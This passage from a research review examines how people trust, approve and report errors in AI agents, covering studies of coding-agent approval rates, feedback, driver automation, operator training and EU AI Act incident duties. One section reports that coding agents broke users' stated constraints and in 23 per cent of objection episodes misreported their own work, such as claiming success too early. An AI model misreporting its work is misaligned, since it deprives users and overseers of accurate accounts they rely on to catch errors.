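Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues (2025), in *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI*, examined whether improvement affects the decision to adopt an AI system. Their pilot study and four experiments had 905 participants in the UK. In one experiment, 195 people saw graphs of how a job candidate or an AI model had performed over time in sales, logistics, law or tattoo design. The line either stayed level or rose to the same final height. They then rated how strongly they would recommend the candidate or model.

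When performance had stayed level, participants recommended humans about 0.8 points more strongly than AI on a ten-point scale. When performance had improved, the gap was about 0.1 points. In a later experiment, 391 people judged tattoo designers, and improvement reduced the gap from about 1.8 points to 0.6.

Improvement did not always help an AI's ratings. In the first experiment, 208 people judged tattoo designers from pictures of their early and recent work. They rated an AI that had improved about one point lower than an AI whose work had been good from the start, and improvement did not significantly narrow the gap between AI and humans. The instructions had defined AI as technology that can learn, so participants had reason to expect any AI to improve.

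All the recommendations were hypothetical, and nobody had to use the AI afterwards, so these results are weaker evidence about operators than the call-centre forecasts, where people's pay depended on how they used the advice.

### When a system improves but trust does not

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, reported an earlier version of their face-finding experiment, with 153 participants, in which the system's accuracy could change. Over three rounds, accuracy rose from 70 to 80 to 90 per cent for some participants, fell by the same steps for others, and stayed at 80 per cent for the rest. Everyone therefore saw 18 errors in 90 images. About half the participants corrected the errors and expected the system to learn from the corrections, while the others only marked each answer right or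 wrong.

Whether or not the system had improved, people who corrected it thought it less accurate and trusted it less than those who only marked its answers. Participants noticed the change in accuracy, but the researchers found no significant effect of that change on trust. They suspect, as in their later experiment, that people remember errors better after correcting them.

Among participants who made corrections, those who saw accuracy rise agreed more strongly that the system had used their information correctly than those who saw no change. The researchers had prepared every answer in advance, so the corrections had not caused the improvement. An operator could likewise credit her own corrections if her vendor installs a better model a few days after she makes them.

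Trust can fall while a system gets better. In Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues' *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), people judged which colour was dominant in an image, with a recommendation from an automated aid. Over 300 rounds, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group, and their trust in it declined. In a second experiment, where reliability rose from 70 to 100 per cent, trust increased.

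Participants who began with a poor aid kept losing trust in it even once it was always right. Dalhousie University, whose laboratory ran the research, offers an explanation on its blog. Participants received no feedback on their performance, and those who began with a poor aid may have learned to ignore it. If they no longer compared its answers with the images, they could not have known that it was improving.

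### Whether visible results explain the disagreement

These studies might disagree because people trust an improving system only when they can see the results. The table compares what participants could see.

| Study | Could people see whether the system was right? | Response to a system that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues | Yes, after each practice round | More weight on its advice than if it had not improved |
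| Milczarski and colleagues | Yes, from graphs or examples of its work | Less preference for humans in two of three experiments |
| Honeycutt and colleagues (2020) | Yes, by looking at the images | Noticed the improvement, but no significant difference in trust |
| Rittenberg and colleagues, starting at 50% | Only by judging the images unaided | Lower trust |
| Rittenberg and colleagues, starting at 70% | Probably only by judging the images unaided | Higher trust |

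Whether people could see the results explains only part of the pattern. It is consistent with the difference between the call-centre forecasters and the people whose aid started at 50 per cent. However, the people reviewing faces could see the results and noticed the improvement but did not trust the system more. Trust also rose when the aid started at 70 per cent, apparently without feedback.

The aid's initial accuracy probably matters too. With two colours to choose from, an aid that is right half the time is no better than tossing a coin, so ignoring it at first was sensible. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research that sets a threshold of 70 to 75 per cent accuracy, below which people may do worse with automation than without it.

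The studies also measured different things. The face reviewers rated statements such as "The system performs reliably", and could reasonably have based their ratings on all 90 images. If they did, similar ratings would be expected, since everyone had seen 18 errors. The call-centre forecasters had to decide how far to follow the next piece of advice, and the latest results mattered most for that decision.

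*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) provides some support for this explanation because it measured both trust and behaviour. The researchers gave 80 people a similar colour task, again without feedback, but had them answer before they saw the aid's recommendation. The aid's reliability either rose from 50 to 100 per cent or fell by the same amount. Trust did not change significantly in either group, but when the aid disagreed with them, people tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the difference between them was.

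Even without feedback, these participants could get some idea of the aid's reliability from how often it agreed with them. Someone who is right 70 per cent of the time would agree with a coin-tossing aid half the time and with a perfect one 70 per cent of the time. People may have responded to the rate of agreement without changing their stated opinion of the aid.

As with the military aviators, what people say about trust may not match what they do. An operator who remembers an agent performing badly in the spring may say in October that she doesn't trust it, while accepting nearly everything it produces. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to show the results to only half the participants, then have all of them rate their trust and decide whether to follow the next piece of advice.

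### From taking advice to delegating work

Delegation carries a further risk because the next task may differ from those on which the system improved. The call-centre adviser got better at forecasting calls, and people then used it for that same task. But suppose an invoice agent's error rate on ordinary invoices falls from 8 to 2 per cent because someone has saved notes on the suppliers' tax codes. If the operator sees this as general progress, she may also let the agent process refunds. The notes don't cover refunds, so its error rate on them may still be 8 per cent.

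The best data on delegation come from coding agents, which often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Users can usually switch these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for the company's agent Claude Code. According to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with about 10 sessions.

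Users may interrupt more because they approve less. Once they have switched off approval requests, they can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months, but the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, so most exchanges with the agent were still short.

The rise in automatic approval does not necessarily mean that individual users became more trusting. Anthropic included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published the results the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, and people who disliked the agent may have left before they could count as experienced. The agent also asks for approval by default, so some of the increase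 may reflect people finding the setting.

*SWE-chat* (2026), a non-Anthropic study of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted the agent in 3.5 to 5.2 per cent of turns, a rate that was stable over time. They also pushed back after about 46 per cent of prompts, for instance by objecting to the agent's response. The stable interruption rate does not rule out Anthropic's finding, because the overall rate can stay the same while each person's rises if new users keep joining. Users who left all the code-writing to the agent pushed back at about the same rate as others, which shows that people who delegate a lot of work may still object often.

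### Approving more of an agent's code

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked the same 400 people over seven months of 2025, which avoids the problem of comparing newcomers with those who stayed. Each person reviewed at least 10 code changes proposed by AI agents in public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Over the same period, 52 per cent of the reviewers became more approving and 28 per cent became less so.

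Reviewers also commented less, averaging 1.01 code comments per review in the earliest tenth of reviews and 0.79 in the latest. They had not become more lenient in general, since the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June. Yu and colleagues conclude that the pattern best fits habituation, meaning that reviewers examined the agents' work less carefully after repeated good experiences.

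Yu and colleagues point out that reviewers who became more approving tended to comment less, and argue that reviewers who had only gained justified trust would have kept inspecting the code as thoroughly. But comments are an imperfect sign of inspection. If the code contained fewer faults, careful reviewers would also approve more of it and find less to comment on. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and some projects may have written better instructions for them. The researchers acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the code improved.

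High approval rates also don't show whether users review requests carefully or approve them out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, and suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. *Introducing "Approve for me" in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports a rate of 97.1 per cent for a week's use of another coding agent. But if 97 per cent of requests are harmless, a careful user will approve 97 per cent of them. To tell care from habit, researchers would have to know how many of the harmful requests users refused.

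### Why usage data do not reveal beliefs

None of these figures shows that people delegated more because they thought the agent was learning. Users have other reasons to delegate. Many Kiro users switched off all approval requests because the interruptions added up, and one was "really tired of approving every single request". *Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) surveyed 21 software engineers and found that the amount of oversight they wanted changed over time and was frustrating to set.

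Developers may also delegate more when errors do less damage. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which developers described what would make them give a coding agent more autonomy. In 59 per cent of responses, they asked for limits on what the agent could do, a clearer view of what it was doing, or a way to undo its changes. One wanted to know that "every change could be cleanly reverted when something goes wrong". Being able to undo changes reduces the loss from each error, which makes checking less worthwhile even if the error rate stays the same.

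The same survey found that developers who thought monitoring and interruptions were more demanding were also more likely to say they approved code they did not fully understand. A tired user and a user who believes the agent has learned may therefore leave identical approval records, but their behaviour should differ in other ways (see table).

| Why a user might stop approving each action | What else she would probably do |
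|---|---|
| She thinks the agent has learned from her corrections | Delegate the kinds of work she has corrected, and go back to approving them if someone deletes its notes |
| She thinks it was reliable from the start | Delegate the work it has always done well, and keep approving the kinds she has had to correct |
| She has heard that a new model is better | Change her settings soon after its release |
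| She is tired of requests | Switch them off after a long run of them, whatever the agent's record |
| She can easily undo its mistakes | Delegate more where backups exist, and less where they don't |

These predictions are untested, and larger logs alone would not test them. Anthropic has analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people, but such records show what people did and typed, not why they changed a setting. Researchers would have to ask users, when they switch off approvals, whether they expect the agent to keep improving, and then observe what they do when it repeats an error they have already corrected. There are now fewer chances to do this, because Anthropic has made automatic approval the default on several of its plans. A new user who never approves an action may not have decided to switch approvals off.

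## How operators correct errors and whether they report them

An operator who finds an error can fix the output herself, tell the agent about the error in conversation, write a lasting instruction, or file a report that a person will read. The table shows what each response does if the invoice agent has again booked one supplier's "R" as "reduced rate".

| What the operator does | Who learns of the error | Whether it can prevent a repeat |
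|---|---|---|
| Changes the tax code in the accounts | Only the operator | No |
| Tells the agent in the chat | Nobody else, unless someone reads the chat | For the rest of the session, and later only if the software saves the correction |
| Adds a line to the shared instruction file | Colleagues who read the file | Often, in sessions that load the file |
| Files a report with her manager or the vendor | Whoever reads the report | Only if that person acts on it |

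Operators can easily mistake a chat message for a report because the agent answers it. If the agent apologises and promises to use the right code, an operator may feel that she has told someone, although no other person knows about the error. Clicking a thumbs-down button can give the same impression, but depending on the product, the feedback may never reach anyone in her company.

Reporting a problem can also help correct errors the agent has already made. If it has misread this supplier's code since March, a new line in the instruction file will help with next week's invoices, but somebody still has to find and correct the old ones. Her manager won't know to look for them unless she reports the problem.

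### How long corrections last

Developers often correct coding agents, and similar problems often come back. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. The model found 16,118 episodes, and in 38 per cent of them the agent had broken a constraint the developer had stated. When a session had at least one episode, the next session in the same project also had one 51.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33.6 per cent after a session with none.

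The difference doesn't prove that the agents had lost the earlier corrections, because some projects are harder and some developers complain more. But in 23 per cent of the episodes the agent had misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. An agent's promise to remember a correction is therefore weak evidence that it will. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, also describes coding agents that lose a project's conventions between sessions and repeat known mistakes.

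Even a written instruction often fails. In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 very long transcripts of work with coding agents and found 142 cases where they could match a user's correction to behaviour that violated it. They turned some of these into 19 test tasks with 29 checks, on matters such as file cleanup and following a required workflow. The task descriptions left out what the user wanted. Six models attempted the tasks with different kinds of help.

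| What the agent had besides the task | Share of the user's preferences it followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| A memory system that retrieved past corrections | 42.5% |
| Every rule, written out in its context | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with automatic checks on its work | 70.1% |

Some agents acknowledged a correction or repeated the rule in their plan, then broke it. The tasks came from cases where agents had already gone against a user's wishes, so agents probably follow ordinary instructions more often than they did here. The meaning of a supplier's tax code may also be easier to apply than a preference about how to work. Agents that knew nothing about the preferences (top row) still satisfied almost a third of them, so an operator could easily credit her correction for something the agent would have done anyway.

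When an operator corrects an agent in conversation, the agent may never save the correction to its stored memory. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) tested coding agents that had tools for saving notes and project instruction files that mentioned memory 32 times. In five runs, no agent saved more than one note. In another run, the researchers put four useful notes in the memory store beforehand, but the agent never opened it in 114 turns.

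Taking back a wrong instruction in conversation may not work either. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes tests of personal agents that had saved users' claims in their notes. With one agent, retracting a claim in conversation lowered the failure rate on related later tasks only from 36.3 to 33.6 per cent. Explicitly correcting the notes worked better and lowered the rate from 35.3 to 29.9 per cent, but about three quarters of the claims were still in the notes afterwards. An operator who has told her agent that "R" always means reverse charge should therefore open the notes and check that the rule is gone.

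### How a belief in learning could reduce reports

An operator who corrects an agent in conversation and believes that it has learned may not report the error, because she thinks the hazard is gone. A deployer that relies on reports then sees too few of the errors and relaxes its checks.

Suppose the agent processes 500 invoices in a week and gets 40 wrong. The operator finds all 40, corrects 30 in conversation only, and reports the other 10. The true error rate is 8 per cent, but the recorded rate is 2 per cent. At the costs assumed earlier, checking is worthwhile only if the error rate is above 2 per cent, so a manager who used the recorded rate would conclude that it isn't worthwhile.

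The recorded rate depends on three things:

recorded rate = true error rate × share of errors found × share of found errors reported

If the operator found only half the errors and reported a quarter of those, the recorded rate would be 1 per cent. Relaxing the checks therefore lowers the recorded rate further and makes the decision to relax them look right.

A fall in reports can also look like learning. If an operator reports 20 of 40 errors in a week in January but only 10 of 40 in a week in April, because she has come to believe that the agent learns from her corrections, the number of recorded errors will halve. Her manager may then also believe that the agent is improving.

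She doesn't need to write a separate report about every error. If her manager already knows that the agent misreads this supplier's code, a tenth report adds little except to the count. Accounting software often logs every change to a tax code, so the deployer could get the count there. The deployer would be misled only if it treated the number of reports as the number of errors.

### How a belief that nothing can change could do the same

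An operator who thinks the agent can never change may stop reporting errors too. She fixes each invoice by hand and sees no point in telling anyone. She may be right about the model, but a report could still prompt her manager to add to the instruction file, send this supplier's invoices to a person or press the vendor for a fix. If the agent can't learn from her, only people can prevent a repeat, and they have to know about the error to do so.

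Research on organisations gives this explanation some support. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) summarises studies which argue that employees may keep quiet about problems when speaking up seems risky or futile. Staff who solve problems on the spot can also get work moving again without fixing the cause. That could happen whether the operator thinks her agent has learned or never will.

Both beliefs could lead to equally few reports but leave different records. An operator who thinks the agent learns will probably keep correcting it in the chat, where the corrections can be counted, while one who has given up will probably just change the invoice. Tang and colleagues left these silent fixes out of their study because chat logs don't show them, but they expect that developers often handle minor coding errors this way. A deployer that looked for unreported errors only in chat logs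 would miss most of the errors found by operators who had given up.

### How often people give feedback or report faults

People rarely use feedback buttons, even when they are annoyed. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers who used an AI assistant in the company's code editor. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent. A language model classed about 7 per cent of turns as negative in tone, roughly twelve times the share that received a click of either kind. A negative turn doesn't always indicate an error, since people also get annoyed at correct answers.

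Nam and colleagues say developers click so rarely because they lack the motivation to interrupt their work. The clicks may also be unrepresentative. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses ratings of Anthropic's Claude, warns that people may be more likely to rate notably good or bad answers. Operators could therefore be least likely to report routine errors, which make up most of an accounts department's problems.

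For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about why they give chatbots so little feedback. Many repeated or rephrased a failed request ("out of sheer laziness", as one put it), and others did the work themselves or started a new chat. Several found it hard to explain what was wrong, and some inexperienced users hadn't known that they could give feedback. One person gave up on feedback if the AI "gets basic things wrong more than twice", which fits the idea that people stop when they expect no change. A belief that the chatbot had already learned was not among the main reasons. However, the interviews were about feedback to the chatbot, and reporting an error to a manager takes more effort.

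Hospitals have studied reporting for longer. *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, a review of 30 studies of medical devices and other health technologies, found that reporting is influenced by fear of punishment and uncertainty about what to report. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* adds that staff may not realise a device was involved, or may not know how to report it. An accounts clerk who finds a wrong tax code could likewise assume that a colleague typed it and not realise that the AI did.

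There is less evidence about medical AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives the hypothetical example of doctors who find an AI triage tool unhelpful and ignore it without telling the manufacturer. It adds that the extent of this underreporting is hard to estimate. In a pilot survey for *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, participants agreed that staff should report faulty AI tools, but wanted a quick and simple way to do it. They may act differently in practice.

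A limited search found no count of unreported AI faults in offices or aviation. Public databases reveal little about everyday office errors. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) acknowledges that its incident data mostly cover newsworthy harms and may miss workers' everyday experiences. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* argues that people may be less willing to describe failures if the account becomes a permanent record with their name on it. It cites research on copier technicians, who shared repair stories among themselves, outside the official documentation.

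### Whether Tesla drivers think they are teaching the car

Drivers who take over from an automated system correct it directly, and some might think that the car learns from this. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) analysed the same 103 interviews with Tesla users that Nordhoff and colleagues used to study complacency. They looked at answers to two questions, which asked why drivers switched the automation off and when it switched itself off. Their categories range from bad weather to embarrassment in front of other road users, but none is about teaching the car.

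A few of the quoted drivers mentioned learning. One would "love to teach the car" how to back into a driveway, which suggests that this driver knew the car couldn't be taught. Another said of tight turns, "you want it to learn, but you don't wanna annoy people". This quote comes closest to expressing a belief that the car learns on the road, but the driver may have meant that it learns when left to drive, in which case taking over would interrupt its learning.

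Other drivers expected improvements to come from Tesla. One thought that the car's odd behaviour around bike lanes would get better "as people report them". Another reported faults but said that without an update the car "pretty much acts the same way". A third said they flagged an overcautious manoeuvre and were ready to take over at the same place next time. These drivers reported problems without expecting an immediate fix, so operators can understand how a system changes and still file reports. But one driver saw no local improvement after a couple of updates and stopped using the system for a while.

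The interviewers didn't ask whether the car learned from takeovers, so these remarks can't show how common any of the beliefs was. Most of the drivers were enthusiasts who followed each new release, so their remarks are poor evidence of what an operator who has never seen a release note, such as an accounts clerk, would believe.

Tesla has since tried to get a reason for every takeover. Wheelfront, a car-news site, reported in 2026 that the software showed drivers a menu of reasons and did not let them dismiss it. The site complained that harmless takeovers, such as parking nearer a charger, were making the data less useful. The menu's original options included "Preference", so Tesla could filter out many harmless takeovers if drivers answered honestly. But a driver who only wants to clear the screen may not answer honestly, so compulsory reporting could produce misleading reports where there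 would otherwise have been none.

### Which steps researchers have measured

Researchers have measured some of the steps by which believing that an AI learns could lead operators to leave errors unreported, but apparently nobody has studied the same operators through all of them.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The operator corrects the agent in conversation | Measured in developers' logs |
| She assumes that it has learned | Measured only in crowdworkers, some of whom researchers had told that their feedback would update the model |
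| She concludes that the hazard has gone | Inferred |
| She therefore files no report | Inferred, since studies find little feedback but give other reasons for it |
| The deployer records too few errors | Follows from the arithmetic if it relies on reports |
| The deployer relaxes its checks | Inferred |

The case for the opposite belief is slightly better, because some people describe giving up on feedback after repeated failures. But the evidence for both beliefs is weaker than the evidence that people skip feedback because it takes effort or because they don't know how to give it. An experiment could compare the two beliefs by telling half of a group of operators that their agent keeps corrections and the other half that it doesn't, then counting how many errors each half reports to a manager. If both halves reported equally few errors, making reporting easier would probably help more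 than correcting anyone's beliefs.

### What EU law requires after a serious incident

For the gravest harms, the EU's AI Act makes reporting a legal duty. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act with the changes that lawmakers made in July 2026. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

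- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The main duty to report falls on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or markets it under its own name. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident to the authorities in the country where it happened as soon as the provider establishes that the system caused it, or probably did. The provider has at most 15 days, or 10 if someone has died, or two for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement of EU law. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

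Under Article 26 of the Act as adopted in 2024, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must also report it, immediately informing first the provider and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider's time limit for reporting can also start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident. In practice, both duties may depend on an operator telling someone what happened. Because they apply to harm that has already occurred, her belief that the agent has since learned would not excuse her silence.

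After reporting, the provider must investigate and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule does not bind individual operators, but their well-meant corrections could also destroy evidence. If an operator deletes a faulty note from the agent's memory before anyone copies it, investigators may never find out why the agent failed.

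The dates changed in 2026. The amendments took effect on 27 July, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk, together with the deployers' duties in Article 26, apply only from these later dates:

| Kind of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
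| AI in products under certain EU safety laws, such as toys | 2 August 2028 |

Because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The amendments also made the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor of systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Office will also receive serious-incident reports.

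Bookkeeping is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and a wrong tax code would rarely cause harm on this scale. So whether anyone hears about the invoice agent's errors depends on the deployer's rules and on what its operators choose to report.

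## Whether teaching operators how a system works improves oversight

If operators check or report too little because they misunderstand how an agent learns, teaching them how it works may help. Researchers have tried similar lessons about writing assistants, music recommenders, cars and game-playing AI. The lessons usually improved people's understanding but did not always make them better at catching errors, and in one experiment the better-informed group let more errors through.

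### A lesson that may have backfired

Rismani and colleagues tested whether a structural mental model, which includes how a system works, leads to better oversight than a functional one. They had 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants each use one to write a cover letter. Whenever participants pressed the Tab key, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. They could insert one or ignore them all, and they could also type instructions to steer the suggestions. The researchers had altered the assistant so that two of every five suggestions contained a grammar or spelling mistake.

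Before writing, half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it worked. A language model produced a list of suggestions, software filtered the list, and the participants' own text and instructions affected the results. The longer video did improve understanding. In a quiz afterwards, 79 per cent of the people who had watched it knew about the filtering, compared with 21 per cent of the others.

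The better-informed group's letters had significantly more errors per word, as counted by Grammarly, a grammar and spelling checker. The researchers had expected that group to accept fewer faulty suggestions and write more accurate letters.

| | Learned how to use it | Also learned how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for suggestions per 100 words | 7.1 | 7.4 |
| Suggestions accepted, as a share of requests | 65% | 69% |
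| Share of accepted suggestions that were faulty | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Faulty suggestions accepted per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Rating for ease of use, out of 5 | 3.9 | 4.4 |

The groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested or accepted suggestions, or in how much they edited them. They did differ significantly in the number of faulty suggestions per 100 words, but not in the share of suggestions that were faulty. The better-informed group also rated the assistant easier to use, though this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for comparing five kinds of rating.

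Both groups were clearly checking the suggestions. If they had chosen at random, about 40 per cent of the suggestions they accepted would have been faulty, far more than actually were. The groups differed by one or two faulty suggestions per 300-word letter.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made the assistant seem more competent and led people to rely on it too much. The detail about filtering could have contributed, though this is a guess. The filter removed duplicates and blocked content, but a viewer could easily have assumed that it also removed mistakes. Overtrust can't fully account for the result, because most people in both groups said they had noticed errors in the suggestions. The researchers also suggest that the better-informed group may have paid more attention to a suggestion's content than to its grammar.

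Factors other than what the lesson taught may also have contributed to the result. Sixteen of the 24 people who learned only how to use the assistant were native English speakers, compared with 10 of the 24 in the better-informed group. When the researchers accounted for native language, neither it nor the choice of video significantly affected how many faulty suggestions people accepted. They did not report the same analysis for the finished letters, which would also contain mistakes that people had typed themselves. The better-informed group may also have been tired by their longer video. Five of them wrongly answered a quiz question about whether the assistant used AI, which everyone in the other group got right. The researchers suspect that the five misread the question.

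An earlier pilot with eight people found the opposite. Faulty suggestions made up 22 per cent of those accepted by the group that learned only how to use the assistant, compared with 11 per cent in the better-informed group. Eight people are too few to show much, but the reversal is a reason to be cautious about the main result as well.

The video did not cover whether the assistant learned from its users, and its published outline does not mention mistakes the assistant might make. The experiment shows that an accurate explanation of a system may not help people catch its errors, but it did not test whether operators would benefit from learning what happens to their corrections.

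### Learning what feedback does

An older experiment comes closer to that question because its system did respond to feedback. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) had 62 people use an online radio service for five days. Users could steer it by rating songs, saying what was wrong with them, or telling it to prefer or avoid music that fitted a description. Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls, and about half had another 15 minutes on how the service worked, including how it decided two artists were similar and where it got its descriptions of them.

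The researchers then tested people's understanding with six questions about what to do in particular situations, such as how to get more music by artists similar to the Beatles. The group with the extra lesson scored higher immediately afterwards and again five days later. Neither group's average score changed significantly over those five days, so people apparently learned little about how the service worked just by using it.

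People without the extra lesson did become more confident, however. On a seven-point scale, they rated their confidence in their understanding at 4.5 on the first day and 5.25 on the last, almost the same as the 5.3 of those who had taken the lesson. An operator who has used an agent for months may likewise feel sure about how it learns without knowing.

There is less evidence that the extra lesson helped people get better music. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their playlists. People whose understanding improved most over the five days were more likely to think that adjusting the service had been worth the effort, but the improvement accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation in answers. These people may simply have been more interested in the service. Since the right song was a matter of taste, the experiment also couldn't measure whether people caught errors.

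Still, this lesson was closer to what an operator needs than the video about the writing assistant, because it helped people choose between kinds of feedback. For example, Kulesza and colleagues note that a specific word such as "Merseybeat" steered the service better than a broad one such as "oldies". An operator makes a similar choice when she decides whether to correct her invoice agent in the chat or in the shared instruction file.

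### Drivers who knew where the system would fail

The strongest evidence that understanding improves oversight comes from driving. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies on Safety* (2020), 78 people drove a simulator with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. Everyone learned how to turn it on and adjust it, and half also received detailed information on what it could and could not do in various situations. In a test before the drive, the half given this information answered 93 per cent of questions correctly, and the others 66 per cent.

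During the drive, the cruise control failed to respond to a work zone, a slow motorcycle and a vehicle positioned to one side of the lane. Drivers who knew more about its limits were more likely to switch it off for the motorcycle, but not for the other two hazards. When drivers switched it off, the better-informed did so sooner in all three situations. Better-informed drivers also had fewer collisions, although there were few overall. *Advanced vehicle technology* appears to describe the same drivers. It reports that those with more accurate mental models also looked at the road ahead more often early in the drive, which is direct evidence of a link between understanding and monitoring.

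The researchers assigned drivers to groups based on their answers to a screening questionnaire rather than at random, so the better-informed drivers may already have known more or been more careful. Those drivers were also more likely to switch off the cruise control when it was correctly slowing down for a vehicle ahead. This may have been sensible caution, but learning about a system's limits could also lead people to intervene when they don't need to.

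Information about limits was not enough for the 16 drivers in a study near Gothenburg, reported in *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025). They drove a car with two automated modes on a public highway. One mode helped with speed and steering but required constant supervision. A hidden driver in the back seat simulated the other mode, which let people stop supervising on certain roads until the car asked them to take over. The researchers explained both modes by email and again in the car before the drive.

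The drivers still made 64 errors. In 37 cases they did something inappropriate, such as trying to turn on the more advanced mode where it wasn't available. In another 25 they confused the modes, and twice they failed to take over properly when prompted. One driver had read about such systems and thought they worked well in the city. Another said, "You can use it anywhere, everywhere." Others were too cautious and kept their hands on the wheel in the mode that didn't require it. Novakazi and colleagues concluded that preconceptions were a major cause, including ideas from the media and from the drivers' own cars.

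Each driver used the original display and one the researchers had designed to make the modes and the driver's responsibilities clearer. Drivers made 31 errors with the original and 33 with the other.

Every driver received the explanations, so the study can't show whether drivers would have made more errors without them. Only five drivers took all 37 inappropriate actions. But the study shows that people can hear about a system's limits and, less than an hour later, act on what they believed before. Written instructions may do even less. *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) cites research which found that car manuals were too technical and abstract to train drivers well.

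### Correcting wrong ideas about a game AI

Some people keep their ideas about AI even after a direct warning. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in research for XAI, a programme on explainable AI run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The researchers recruited people who had played the strategy game StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours. In a small version of the game, each player defended a base with two groups of soldiers and could hand one group to an AI. The researchers made the AI fail in about a third of the rounds, so players did best if they learned when to use it.

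During pilot tests, the researchers told players what to expect of the AI, but many still misjudged it. Some saw a few failures and decided it was terrible. Others understood a correct explanation of a failure but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Many described the AI as if it were a person, saying, for example, that it was "scared of the big enemies". Their experience with commercial games probably contributed, because developers design the AI in those games to behave as players expect.

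The researchers then gave players a guided tutorial with replays of earlier rounds. Players saw sharply contrasting examples of the AI doing well and badly, with explanations in the language of the game. They had to read some explanations aloud and say what they meant before exploring others on their own. Druce and colleagues report that the tutorial helped correct players' wrong ideas and that players then performed better with the AI. The researchers found no evidence that playing with the AI before the explanations led to significant improvement.

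Players made better choices about when to use the AI and also learned to work around its faults. In one case, the AI failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood this could use their own soldiers to draw the enemy elsewhere. Similarly, an operator who knows that her agent misreads one supplier's code could send that supplier's invoices to a person.

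The training combined examples, explanations and a tutorial, so it is unclear which mattered most. The AI's faults also followed fixed rules that players could learn, whereas a language model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Druce, Harradon and Tittle, 2021) reports a related experiment in which explanations increased users' trust in an AI system and their acceptance of it. Greater trust would improve oversight only if users had trusted the system too little before.

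### Practice before people choose for themselves

Training can also have people practise good habits, with little explanation of the system. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, had people study ship movements with a machine-learning aid. At first, participants had to collect a lot of evidence and use the aid often. Later, they could choose how much evidence to collect and when to use the aid.

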